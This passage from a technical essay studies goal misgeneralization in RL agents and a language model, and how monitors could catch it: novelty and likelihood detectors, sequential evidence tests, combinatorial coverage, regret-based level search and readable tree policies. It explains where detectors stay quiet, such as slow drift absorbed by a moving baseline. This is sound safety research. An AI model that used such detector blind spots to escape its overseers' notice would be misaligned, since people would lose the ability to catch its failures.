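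A monitor would have to compare the agent's route with the best route under that reward to catch this mistake. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 50-step detour for a useless key lowers the value of the next chest by only about 5%, which could easily fall below an alarm threshold. But if the agent stays under the inventory display until time runs out, it loses the full value of every unopened chest.

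## What can flag a case in which no single observation looks unusual?

Some changes build up over many steps or involve the number of objects, so a detector that judges one frame at a time can easily miss them. To catch them, the detector would need a memory of past steps, a count of objects, or a fixed record of what was normal. Shah and colleagues published four such cases in 2022, alongside their repeat of CoinRun. They did not run a novelty detector on these cases, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from the rules of each task.

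| Case | What changes | What a detector needs | When it could fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting spheres with a partner | The partner leads the agent to the wrong spheres | Memory of recent rewards | After one to three penalties |
| Monsters and shields | The agent outlasts the monsters | A count of monsters | When the last monster disappears |
| Chopping trees | The agent's own chopping thins out the trees | A count of trees and a fixed limit | Before the last tree falls |
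| Arithmetic by a language model | The problem contains no unknowns | A count of unknowns and questions | Before or at the first needless question |

### A partner that leads the wrong way

In the first case, an agent in a three-dimensional world must visit coloured spheres in a cyclic order that is chosen at random for each episode. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained the agent alongside an expert bot scripted to follow the correct order. The first sphere always earns the agent +1. After that, a correct sphere earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Either direction around the cycle is correct, but with five spheres a random guess at the whole order is right only one time in twelve. The expert appeared and disappeared at random during training, so the agent learned to follow it and then repeat the route alone.

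Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert, repeatedly incurred penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy.

The agent's network receives the previous step's reward as an input, so the agent had the information it needed to stop following. Bhoopchand and colleagues found one neuron in the network that fires while the agent is inside a sphere, regardless of the reward it got there. A detector that read only that neuron would miss the penalties, although other neurons may respond to them.

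No single frame reveals the anti-expert, because each one shows a partner moving between spheres, as in training. Even its whole route can look normal. If the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, an agent that follows an anti-expert through 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 receives a penalty at every sphere after the first. But that order could be correct in another episode, where an expert would take the same route. A detector therefore has to consider the route and the rewards together, much as a CoinRun detector has to consider both the coin and the wall.

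A monitor given the correct order could flag the anti-expert as soon as it headed for a wrong sphere, before the agent got there. But such a monitor could also check the agent's route directly, so it wouldn't need a novelty signal.

### How many penalties are enough?

Penalties are normal when the agent is alone and has never seen the expert, because it can't know the correct order. The detector should therefore count only visits made while the partner is visible.

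Suppose that 5% of those visits, leaving out the first, bring a penalty with the expert and 90% do with the anti-expert. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a test that could use these numbers. At each step, it divides the probability of an agent's action under a suspected policy by its probability under the expected policy, then multiplies the ratios together. The same calculation works for rewards:

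$$E_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{p_{\text{anti}}(r_i)}{p_{\text{expert}}(r_i)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at visit $i$, not counting the first sphere. Each penalty multiplies the evidence $E_t$ by 0.9/0.05 = 18, and each positive reward by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11. If the partner is an ordinary expert, the probability that the evidence ever reaches a threshold $b$ during the episode is at most $1/b$, however many visits the episode contains.

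| Penalties before the alarm | Evidence | Ordinary episodes with a false alarm | Agent's score at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | At most 5.6% | 0 |
| 2 | 324 | At most 0.3% | −1 |
| 3 | 5,832 | At most 0.02% | −2 |

The expert bot scored about 23.5 in a five-sphere game on flat ground. If that was over a full episode of 1,800 steps, it reached a sphere about every 77 steps. An agent that followed an anti-expert at the same pace would reach 23 spheres and score about −21. An alarm at the third penalty would come at around step 310, early enough to prevent the remaining 19 penalties.

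A partner that misleads the agent only occasionally is harder to catch. Gauthier and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average wait for an alarm, which here is

$$\frac{\log b+C}{D}$$

visits. $D$ is the KL divergence between the two reward distributions, and $C$ is the most that one visit can change the logarithm of the evidence. With $b=1{,}000$, the bound is about 4 visits for the anti-expert. For a partner that causes penalties on 20% of visits, it is about 59, more than fit into two episodes. In two small grid games, Gauthier and colleagues confirmed that halving the size of a deviation makes the wait about four times as long.

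The test also works poorly if the partner starts out well. Bhoopchand and colleagues had a bot lead the agent correctly for 900 steps and then incorrectly, and the agent followed it throughout. Ten positive rewards would lower the evidence so much that it would need another 11 penalties to reach 1,000. A monitor could avoid this by never letting the evidence fall below 1, much as DEXTER+C keeps its running total from falling below zero. Three penalties would be enough again, but the $1/b$ limit would no longer hold, so someone would have to find a suitable threshold by simulation.

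In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) set an alarm threshold using the rewards of a fixed agent over many ordinary episodes. They join randomly chosen episodes into long artificial runs and choose the threshold so that 5% of these runs raise an alarm. Because they sample whole episodes, they don't have to assume that successive rewards are independent. On three simulated control tasks, the false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes.

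Greenberg and Mannor's detector scores a sequence of rewards $x$ by the weighted sum $\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of rewards at different times in an episode. Parts of an episode where rewards usually vary a lot therefore count for less. Suppose the total rewards in the two halves of an episode vary independently, with variances of 1 and 100, and both fall by 1 point. The plain sum falls by only about 0.2 standard deviations, but the weighted sum falls by about 1. The detector can also raise an alarm partway through an episode. When Greenberg and Mannor increased the penalty for movement, it usually did so within a few episodes.

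For the sphere task, the reference set should include only episodes in which the expert stayed throughout. Otherwise, the expert's random disappearances would make penalties look normal. Bhoopchand and colleagues already ran such episodes during training to measure how much the agent gained from the expert.

### Shields after the last monster

In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent receives a reward of +1 for collecting an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. If it holds a shield, the collision carries no penalty and destroys both the shield and the monster. The best plan is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

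Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, but the agents often destroyed all of them later. In the videos, an agent trained on 25-step episodes still collected many extra shields once the monsters were gone. It also collected some apples, so its goal lay somewhere between the intended one and always preferring shields. Agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes switched almost entirely to apples.

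The simplest detector would track the step number and raise an alarm at step 26, the first step beyond the 25-step agents' training. But if monsters were still around, a supervisor who then steered the agent away from shields would leave it unprotected. A similar alarm at step 101 for the 100-step agents would be needless, since they behaved almost exactly like the agents trained for 200 steps. The step number only roughly indicates whether any monsters are left, which is what matters.

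A detector that scores each square separately could even rate a board with no monsters as less surprising than the training frames. Suppose every training frame shows five monsters, so each of the 196 squares holds one about 2.6% of the time. A monster then has a surprise of 5.3 bits and an empty square about 0.04 bits. The total is about 34 bits for a frame with five monsters and only 7 bits for one with none. The empty board has the lowest possible total, so an alarm for high surprise would not flag it.

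A detector that counts the monsters can flag such a case. A count of zero was rare in the 25-step episodes, so the detector could fire when the last monster disappears, before the agent sets off for another shield. Some of these alarms would be unnecessary, because the agent sometimes goes for an apple next.

The agent may already have wasted effort by then. If two monsters are left and it holds two shields, a third shield is useless. Let $h_t$ be the number of shields it holds and $m_t$ the number of monsters left:

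$$U_t=h_t-m_t.$$

This surplus starts at −5. Destroying a monster with a shield lowers both the shield count and the monster count by one, so only picking up a shield raises the surplus. A positive value means the agent holds more shields than it can use, assuming no new monsters appear. But if the agent often collected spare shields during its 25 training steps, a positive surplus would look familiar and a novelty detector would not flag it.

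Reward history would probably not help. With no monsters left, the agent can't incur penalties, so its average reward could even rise while it passes up apples. The reference rewards also stop at step 25, so a detector that compares each step with the same step in training can't check later steps.

### Trees that disappear as the agent learns

Tree Gridworld has no separate test phase. The agent learns continuously on a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees and earns +1 for each tree it chops. If there are $n$ trees and $n$ is below 10, a new one appears at each step with probability

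$$r(n)=\max\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

This is about 29% with nine trees, 9% with one and one in a million with none.

Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the grid at once. At first, the agent moved randomly and rarely chopped a tree, so most copies had ten trees. As it improved, its reward rose and the number of trees fell, until it had cleared most copies. It then earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave trees standing when they were scarce. After that, the copies usually had between six and nine trees. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never recovered.

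The failure started when the agent was earning its highest reward so far. Until then, getting better at chopping had always increased its reward, so everything it had experienced fit both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible".

A detector that keeps updating its idea of normal could miss this completely. Suppose it compares the average number of trees per copy, $n_t$, with a moving baseline $b_t$:

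$$b_{t+1}=b_t+\eta\,(n_t-b_t).$$

With $\eta=0.01$, the baseline moves 1% of the way towards the current count at each step. If the average fell steadily from ten trees to zero over 10,000 steps, the baseline would lag by only 0.1 trees. That gap would be too small to trigger an alarm, and soon afterwards the detector would treat bare ground as normal. If the same fall took 100 steps, the gap would reach about six trees, which would be easier to detect.

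A detector with a fixed reference would catch the slow decline, but designers would have to choose the reference carefully. If the reference were the ten trees of the random phase, a sensitive detector would also flag the final policy, which keeps six to nine trees and harvests them sustainably. With a fixed limit of three trees, the detector would usually not flag that policy.

The alarm must come before the agent chops down the last tree. An alarm with one tree left would still leave time to recover if someone stopped the agent immediately, because the grid would grow back to ten trees in about 49 steps on average. With no trees left, a single tree would take about a million steps to appear.

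A drop in reward would come too late for a copy of Tree Gridworld that was already bare, but if the copies didn't all collapse at the same time, an alarm from the first few could save the rest. Greenberg and Mannor's method for setting thresholds doesn't fit this case, because it assumes a fixed agent and separate episodes, and Tree Gridworld has neither.

### Needless questions about arithmetic

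The last case involves a language model and no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten examples of evaluating simple expressions. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in the example asked for both values before answering. They also wrote in the prompt that there could be "zero or more" unknowns and that the computer gives the answer once it has all the values.

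The test used 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns from zero to three. The model asked suitable questions when there was one unknown or three. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked redundant questions before answering, such as what 6 was, as if it had to ask at least one question first.

A program that counts letters could flag 6 + 2 before the model responds, because all ten examples had two letters and this problem has none. But it would flag problems with one or three letters just as strongly, and the model handled those correctly. With add-one smoothing over the four possible counts, each new count has a probability of 1/14 and a surprise of 3.8 bits. If the three new kinds of problem were equally common, only a third of the flags would be useful.

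Comparing two counts would work better. Let $q$ be the number of questions asked so far and $u$ the number of unknowns in the expression. In the examples, $q-u$ never rises above zero. It reaches 1 when the model asks about the 6, but stays at or below zero when the model asks one question about one unknown or three about three. A program that checked each question before the user received it could block the needless one. As with keys and chests, someone has to choose which counts to compare.

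A text-likelihood score wouldn't require that choice. It measures how surprising each token (a unit of text the model processes) is, given the text before it. Whether it would flag 6 + 2 depends on how the detector combines the scores for individual tokens.

Suppose an expression begins with "6 +". Based on the examples, the model assigns 90% probability to a letter coming next and 10% to a digit. A particular letter then has a surprise of about 4.9 bits, and a particular digit 6.6 bits. If the expression stops after the digit, to which the model also assigned 10% probability, the stop adds 3.3 bits. An ordinary ending has two letters with a sign between them, and the sign adds 1 bit.

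| Expression | Total surprise after "6 +" | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + j + k | 10.7 bits | 2.7 bits |
| 6 + j | 8.2 bits | 4.1 bits |
| 6 + 2 | 10.0 bits | 5.0 bits |

The averages count the end of the expression as a token. A detector that used the total would rate 6 + 2 as slightly more ordinary than a familiar problem, because 6 + 2 is shorter. A detector that used the average would flag 6 + 2 but might also flag 6 + j, which the model could handle. The probabilities are invented, so only a test on the real model could show which effect is larger.

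The likelihood of the model's response is probably a worse signal. In every example, a question follows the expression, so another question may well be the model's most likely continuation. Its needless question would then look familiar for the same reason that the CoinRun agent's run to the wall did.

A detector could also monitor the model's internal activations. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) builds a fixed prototype from a language-model agent's activations during normal runs, then flags an agent whose activations move too far from it. The prototype doesn't update as the agent runs, so gradual change can't shift the baseline. However, the method is meant to catch compromised agents, and asking a needless question is a different kind of failure. If the prototype were built from problems with two unknowns, the detector might also flag problems with one or three, as the simple letter count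 would.

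## Can the weakness be found before deployment, and when is a quiet detector misleading?

Before anyone moves a coin, a designer can find evidence that an agent may be following the wall. This evidence can come from the training data, from a search for levels on which the agent does badly, or sometimes from the policy itself. These checks can also reveal failures that a novelty signal misses, because an agent can meet a situation thousands of times in training without learning how to handle it.

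### Listing what never came apart

Some software faults appear only when particular settings are combined, so testers often check whether their tests cover every pair of settings. The same check works for training data. The designer lists the features that could matter, called factors, and the values each can take. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of $t$ values that appear in a dataset, with $t=2$ for pairs.

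Researchers at Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have adapted this idea to machine learning. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a version that compares two datasets. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes it as the proportion of combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other. In the frame-count example, the test frames show four combinations of coin and wall, two of which never occur in training, so the difference is 50%.

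That comparison needs test levels, but ordinary coverage needs only the training data and a list of what is possible. Suppose the designer also records whether an enemy is in view, and finds one in 300 of the 1,000 training frames.

| Pair | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, wall | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 2 of 4 |
| Coin, enemy | 20 | 80 | 280 | 620 | 4 of 4 |
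| Wall, enemy | 20 | 80 | 280 | 620 | 4 of 4 |

The two zeros in the first row are the missing coin-and-wall combinations that cause the CoinRun problem. Training covers the other 10 of the 12 combinations, or 83%. With ten yes-or-no features, there would be 45 pairs and 180 combinations, and coverage would be 98.9% if only these two were missing. The designer should therefore read the list of missing combinations as well as the percentage.

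Adding more levels of the same kind would not change either zero. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary of this line of work, makes the general point that coverage can show where even large volumes of data are inadequate.

The table would also flag the lamp that always hung beside the wall. A monitor that reacts to the lamp interrupts the agent needlessly, but a false alarm before deployment does little harm. The designer can check the game's code to see which object gives the reward, or move each flagged object in some of the training levels.

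*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used coverage on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to select test sets that stressed classifiers and training sets that made them more robust. No one appears to have applied coverage to CoinRun, but if the coin and the wall are both on the list, it is safe to infer that coverage would have flagged them.

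The main limitation is that the designer must choose which features the table records. The designer must also choose how to divide continuous quantities into a finite number of ranges. If the table records only whether the coin is in the left, middle or right third of a level, a coin beside the wall and a coin well short of it can get the same value, and the table can't show that only one of these positions occurred.

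Finer values create the opposite problem. If training levels in the key-collecting example have one to five keys and twice as many chests, they cover only five of the 25 possible pairs of key count and chest count. Of the 20 missing pairs, only four have more keys than chests, the condition that exposed the agent's wrong goal. The designer would have to work out which of the 20 matter.

### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

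A search based on regret doesn't require anyone to name the wall. Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible return on a level $\theta$:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

In the earlier level with the coin on a ledge, the best return is 9.05 and an agent that runs underneath gets 0, so its regret is 9.05. On an ordinary level, the same agent has almost no regret. A program that searches for high regret will therefore favour levels with a misplaced coin as long as the agent ignores the coin.

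Searching for levels with low returns instead of high regret works badly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a search for the lowest return mostly stored mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These mazes made up around 80% of the stored levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. Agents trained this way didn't learn to solve ordinary mazes. Searching for high regret avoids this problem because regret is zero when no policy could have done better.

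The paper proves one theorem about standard training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels, and another about training against regret. In the first theorem, returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, meaning that pursuing the proxy goal there can lower the true return by more than $C$, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The theorem also assumes that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

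If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment. Its true return there is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible, where $\beta$ is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment. With $\alpha=1\%$, $\varepsilon=2\%$, $\beta=90\%$ and $C=0.5$, the shortfall exceeds 0.45.

The proof is that a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$. The theorem shows that such a policy can be mistaken for a good one, but not that training will find it, which depends on inductive bias.

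The second theorem concerns a policy that makes its worst-case regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is any distribution of levels that an adversary might choose. If training comes within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, the policy falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best true return in deployment, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training mix. The reason is that some policy is optimal on every level and has no regret anywhere. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it can't have more than $\varepsilon$ of regret under any distribution.

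This guarantee has demanding conditions:

- The adversary can choose any level that might occur in deployment.
- The reward is correct on all of those levels.
- The adversary finds the worst levels. If it only comes close, its error weakens the guarantee.
- The policy observes the whole level.

CoinRun does not meet the last condition, because its agent sees only the part of the level on screen. Two levels can look identical at a fork even though the coin lies above in one and below in the other, and no single policy does best in both. The paper extends the theorem to such games by adding a term for regret that no policy can avoid. The guarantee is weak if this regret is much greater on the adversary's levels than in deployment.

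### What the search achieved in grid worlds

The experiments used three games on a 13-by-13 grid. In one, cheese normally lies in the top-left corner of a maze, and in another it normally lies on a dish. The third normally has 3 keys and 10 chests but can have 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the key game. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

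The paper compared standard training with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritised level replay stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also edits the stored levels, such as by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't separate the cheese from the corner or the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests.

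| Game | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed | Results of regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded below that |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at lower shares than standard training |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every share above zero with exact regret, but did worse than standard training with estimated regret |

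The last row shows how much the results depend on measuring regret accurately. The exact version computed the best possible return with a path-finding algorithm written for each game. The estimated version used the best return any attempt had achieved on that level so far. If every attempt misses the reward, the recorded best and the estimated regret are both zero, so the search discards a level it should keep. In the key game, chests are scarce on distinguishing levels, so the agent is unlikely to earn a high return there by chance.

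With exact regret, ACCEL was also robust in the two cheese games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods. When training included no distinguishing levels, replay could not find any. ACCEL found them and prevented the failure only when the experimenters let its edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests.

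The original CoinRun experiment was a case of this kind, since no training level had a misplaced coin. A regret search limited to those ordinary levels would have found nothing wrong. An editor that could move any object would probably have exposed the agent's weakness quickly, because the agent sometimes hits a misplaced coin by accident, and the search can use those runs as evidence that a higher return is possible. The designer would have to let the search move the coin, but wouldn't have to suspect that the coin was the problem.

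Regret-based training also left gaps. The experimenters looked for them by building 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but with the cheese in a different place each time. Policies from more advanced methods handled more of these positions, but some still failed at certain positions, and a high average score can hide these failures.

The paper used regret to choose training levels. A designer could also search for the levels where a finished agent has the highest regret, without training it further, and look at what those levels have in common. This would test the agent before deployment, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

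### Reading the policy

If a policy is small enough to read, its rules may show what it ignores. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives an example from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The case study first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024).

In the DistShift environment, an agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava was always in the same place. Marton trained a decision tree as the agent's policy. It picks each action by checking whether particular objects occupy particular squares near the agent.

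The tree solved the training level consistently, but when Marton read its rules, he found that it had learned to follow the wall by keeping an empty square on its left, and not to step into lava. It had not learned to find the goal or to get around lava in general. The agent got stuck in new levels where the goal and lava were elsewhere. After Marton retrained it on levels with random positions, the agent identified the goal, walked to it, and solved the new levels.

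Marton reports that policies without readable rules failed in the same way. The problem did not show in their training scores, and without the tree, someone would have had to design the right test levels or use other tools to find it.

Marton's label for the failure, goal misgeneralization, is doubtful. An agent that gets stuck looks more like one that has lost its skills, and training on a single fixed layout encourages an agent to memorise a route. CoinRun's agent, by contrast, trained on 100,000 varied levels and kept its skills. Marton's case study still shows that reading a policy can reveal a missing goal before a test does.

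The tree must be the policy that runs. A common shortcut is to train a neural network and then fit a tree that imitates it. In Marton's control tasks, the imitation trees scored 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations worse than the networks they came from, so a designer who read one of those trees could draw the wrong conclusion about the network. Marton avoided this by training the tree directly with PPO, and the policy he trained was almost the same as the one he read.

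The method would be hard to use on CoinRun's images. A tree of this kind tests one input at a time, and the brightness of one pixel doesn't tell a reader much about coins. The designer could use named objects as inputs instead, as MiniGrid does, but would then have to choose the objects. If no test in the tree uses the coin or anything computed from it, the coin can't affect the tree's choices. If a test does use it, the reader still has to work out whether the result leads the agent to the coin.

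### Why "seen in training" doesn't mean "learned"

Suppose that 1% of the 100,000 CoinRun training levels had contained a misplaced coin that an agent heading for the end of the level would miss. A novelty detector fitted to the training levels would then have had 1,000 such levels in its data. If the coin is in view for 20 of a level's 200 frames, about one training frame in 1,000 would show a misplaced coin.

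In the earlier example, keeping false alarms to 5% of levels required a threshold that only one ordinary frame in 3,900 would exceed. A misplaced coin is now too common to score above it, so the detector stays quiet. A looser threshold might still catch the coin, but with many more false alarms.

The agent may still have learned nothing from those levels. If it fails on all 1,000 and does perfectly on the rest, it loses at most 1% of the normalised return, so its average will look nearly perfect. The detector correctly stays quiet, because the situation did occur in the training data, but this misleads a supervisor who takes it to mean that the agent can handle the situation.

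The corner game shows that this can happen. Its agents trained for 200 million steps in stretches of 128, so each agent met about 1.56 million levels if every stretch used a new one. When 1% of levels had the cheese placed at random, that came to about 15,600 levels, and the mouse could reach the cheese in roughly 93% of them. Agents with standard training still went to the corner.

The monster game of Shah and colleagues is a similar case. The agents that kept collecting shields had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, so their experience contained enough information to tell the two goals apart. But preferring shields had worked well enough in training.

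When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it, and more randomisation helped further. An agent that ran to the wall and ignored all of those coins would have lost at most 2% of its normalised return, so standard training could have produced such an agent, but it largely didn't. This is consistent with the first theorem, which establishes only that the failure is possible.

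No single percentage therefore marks when an agent learns the right goal, partly because the result also depends on how the observation represents each object. In the dish game, the observation gave the dish's position in six grids but the cheese's in only one. When the experimenters cut the dish to one grid as well, even standard training became fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. A detector that counted how often the cheese and the dish were in different places would have recorded the same frequency in both versions, although the agents learned different things.

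More training doesn't always fix misgeneralization. In the original dish game with 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, standard agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, standard agents trained for 1,500 million steps still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a related result from a pilot study of classical machine-learning algorithms on one open dataset: uneven frequencies of feature combinations could raise or lower performance, and adding more data might not remove the effect.

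Where the variation occurs also matters. Spreading coins over only the rightmost 20% of each level provided enough variation for Shah and colleagues' agent, but Langosco and colleagues' maze agents needed more. Those agents trained with cheese placed in regions of different sizes. As the region grew, they performed better on mazes with cheese anywhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

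The difference may come from how well the old strategy still works. A character that runs right can pass under a coin on a ledge and miss it, even near the end of a level. A mouse that heads for the upper-right corner ends up near the cheese and has only a short search left. The two agents also differed in memory, learning algorithm and number of training levels, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

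The maze result also shows how a coarse detector can mislead. With a region of 5 by 5 squares, the cheese was away from the exact corner in most training mazes. A detector that recorded only whether the cheese was in the corner would have recorded both values many times during training, so it would stay quiet wherever the cheese was. One that recorded the cheese's distance from the corner could still flag cheese outside the region, where the mouse's preference for the corner could make it miss the cheese.

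A designer can look for cases where a quiet detector is misleading by adding the agent's average return for each combination to the coverage table, which already lists how often each one occurred. In the example with 1,000 misplaced coins, the average return would be 99% of the maximum over all levels but zero over the levels with a misplaced coin.

If nobody has identified the right features, the designer can sort the training levels by regret. In CoinRun, it would be enough to list the levels where the agent reached the end without the coin and look for what they share. The designer could also leave those levels out when fitting the detector, so that it would treat a level as familiar only if the agent had handled similar levels correctly. A misplaced coin would then count as new again, and a detector that tracked the coin and the wall together could flag it. Nobody has yet tested this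 on CoinRun.
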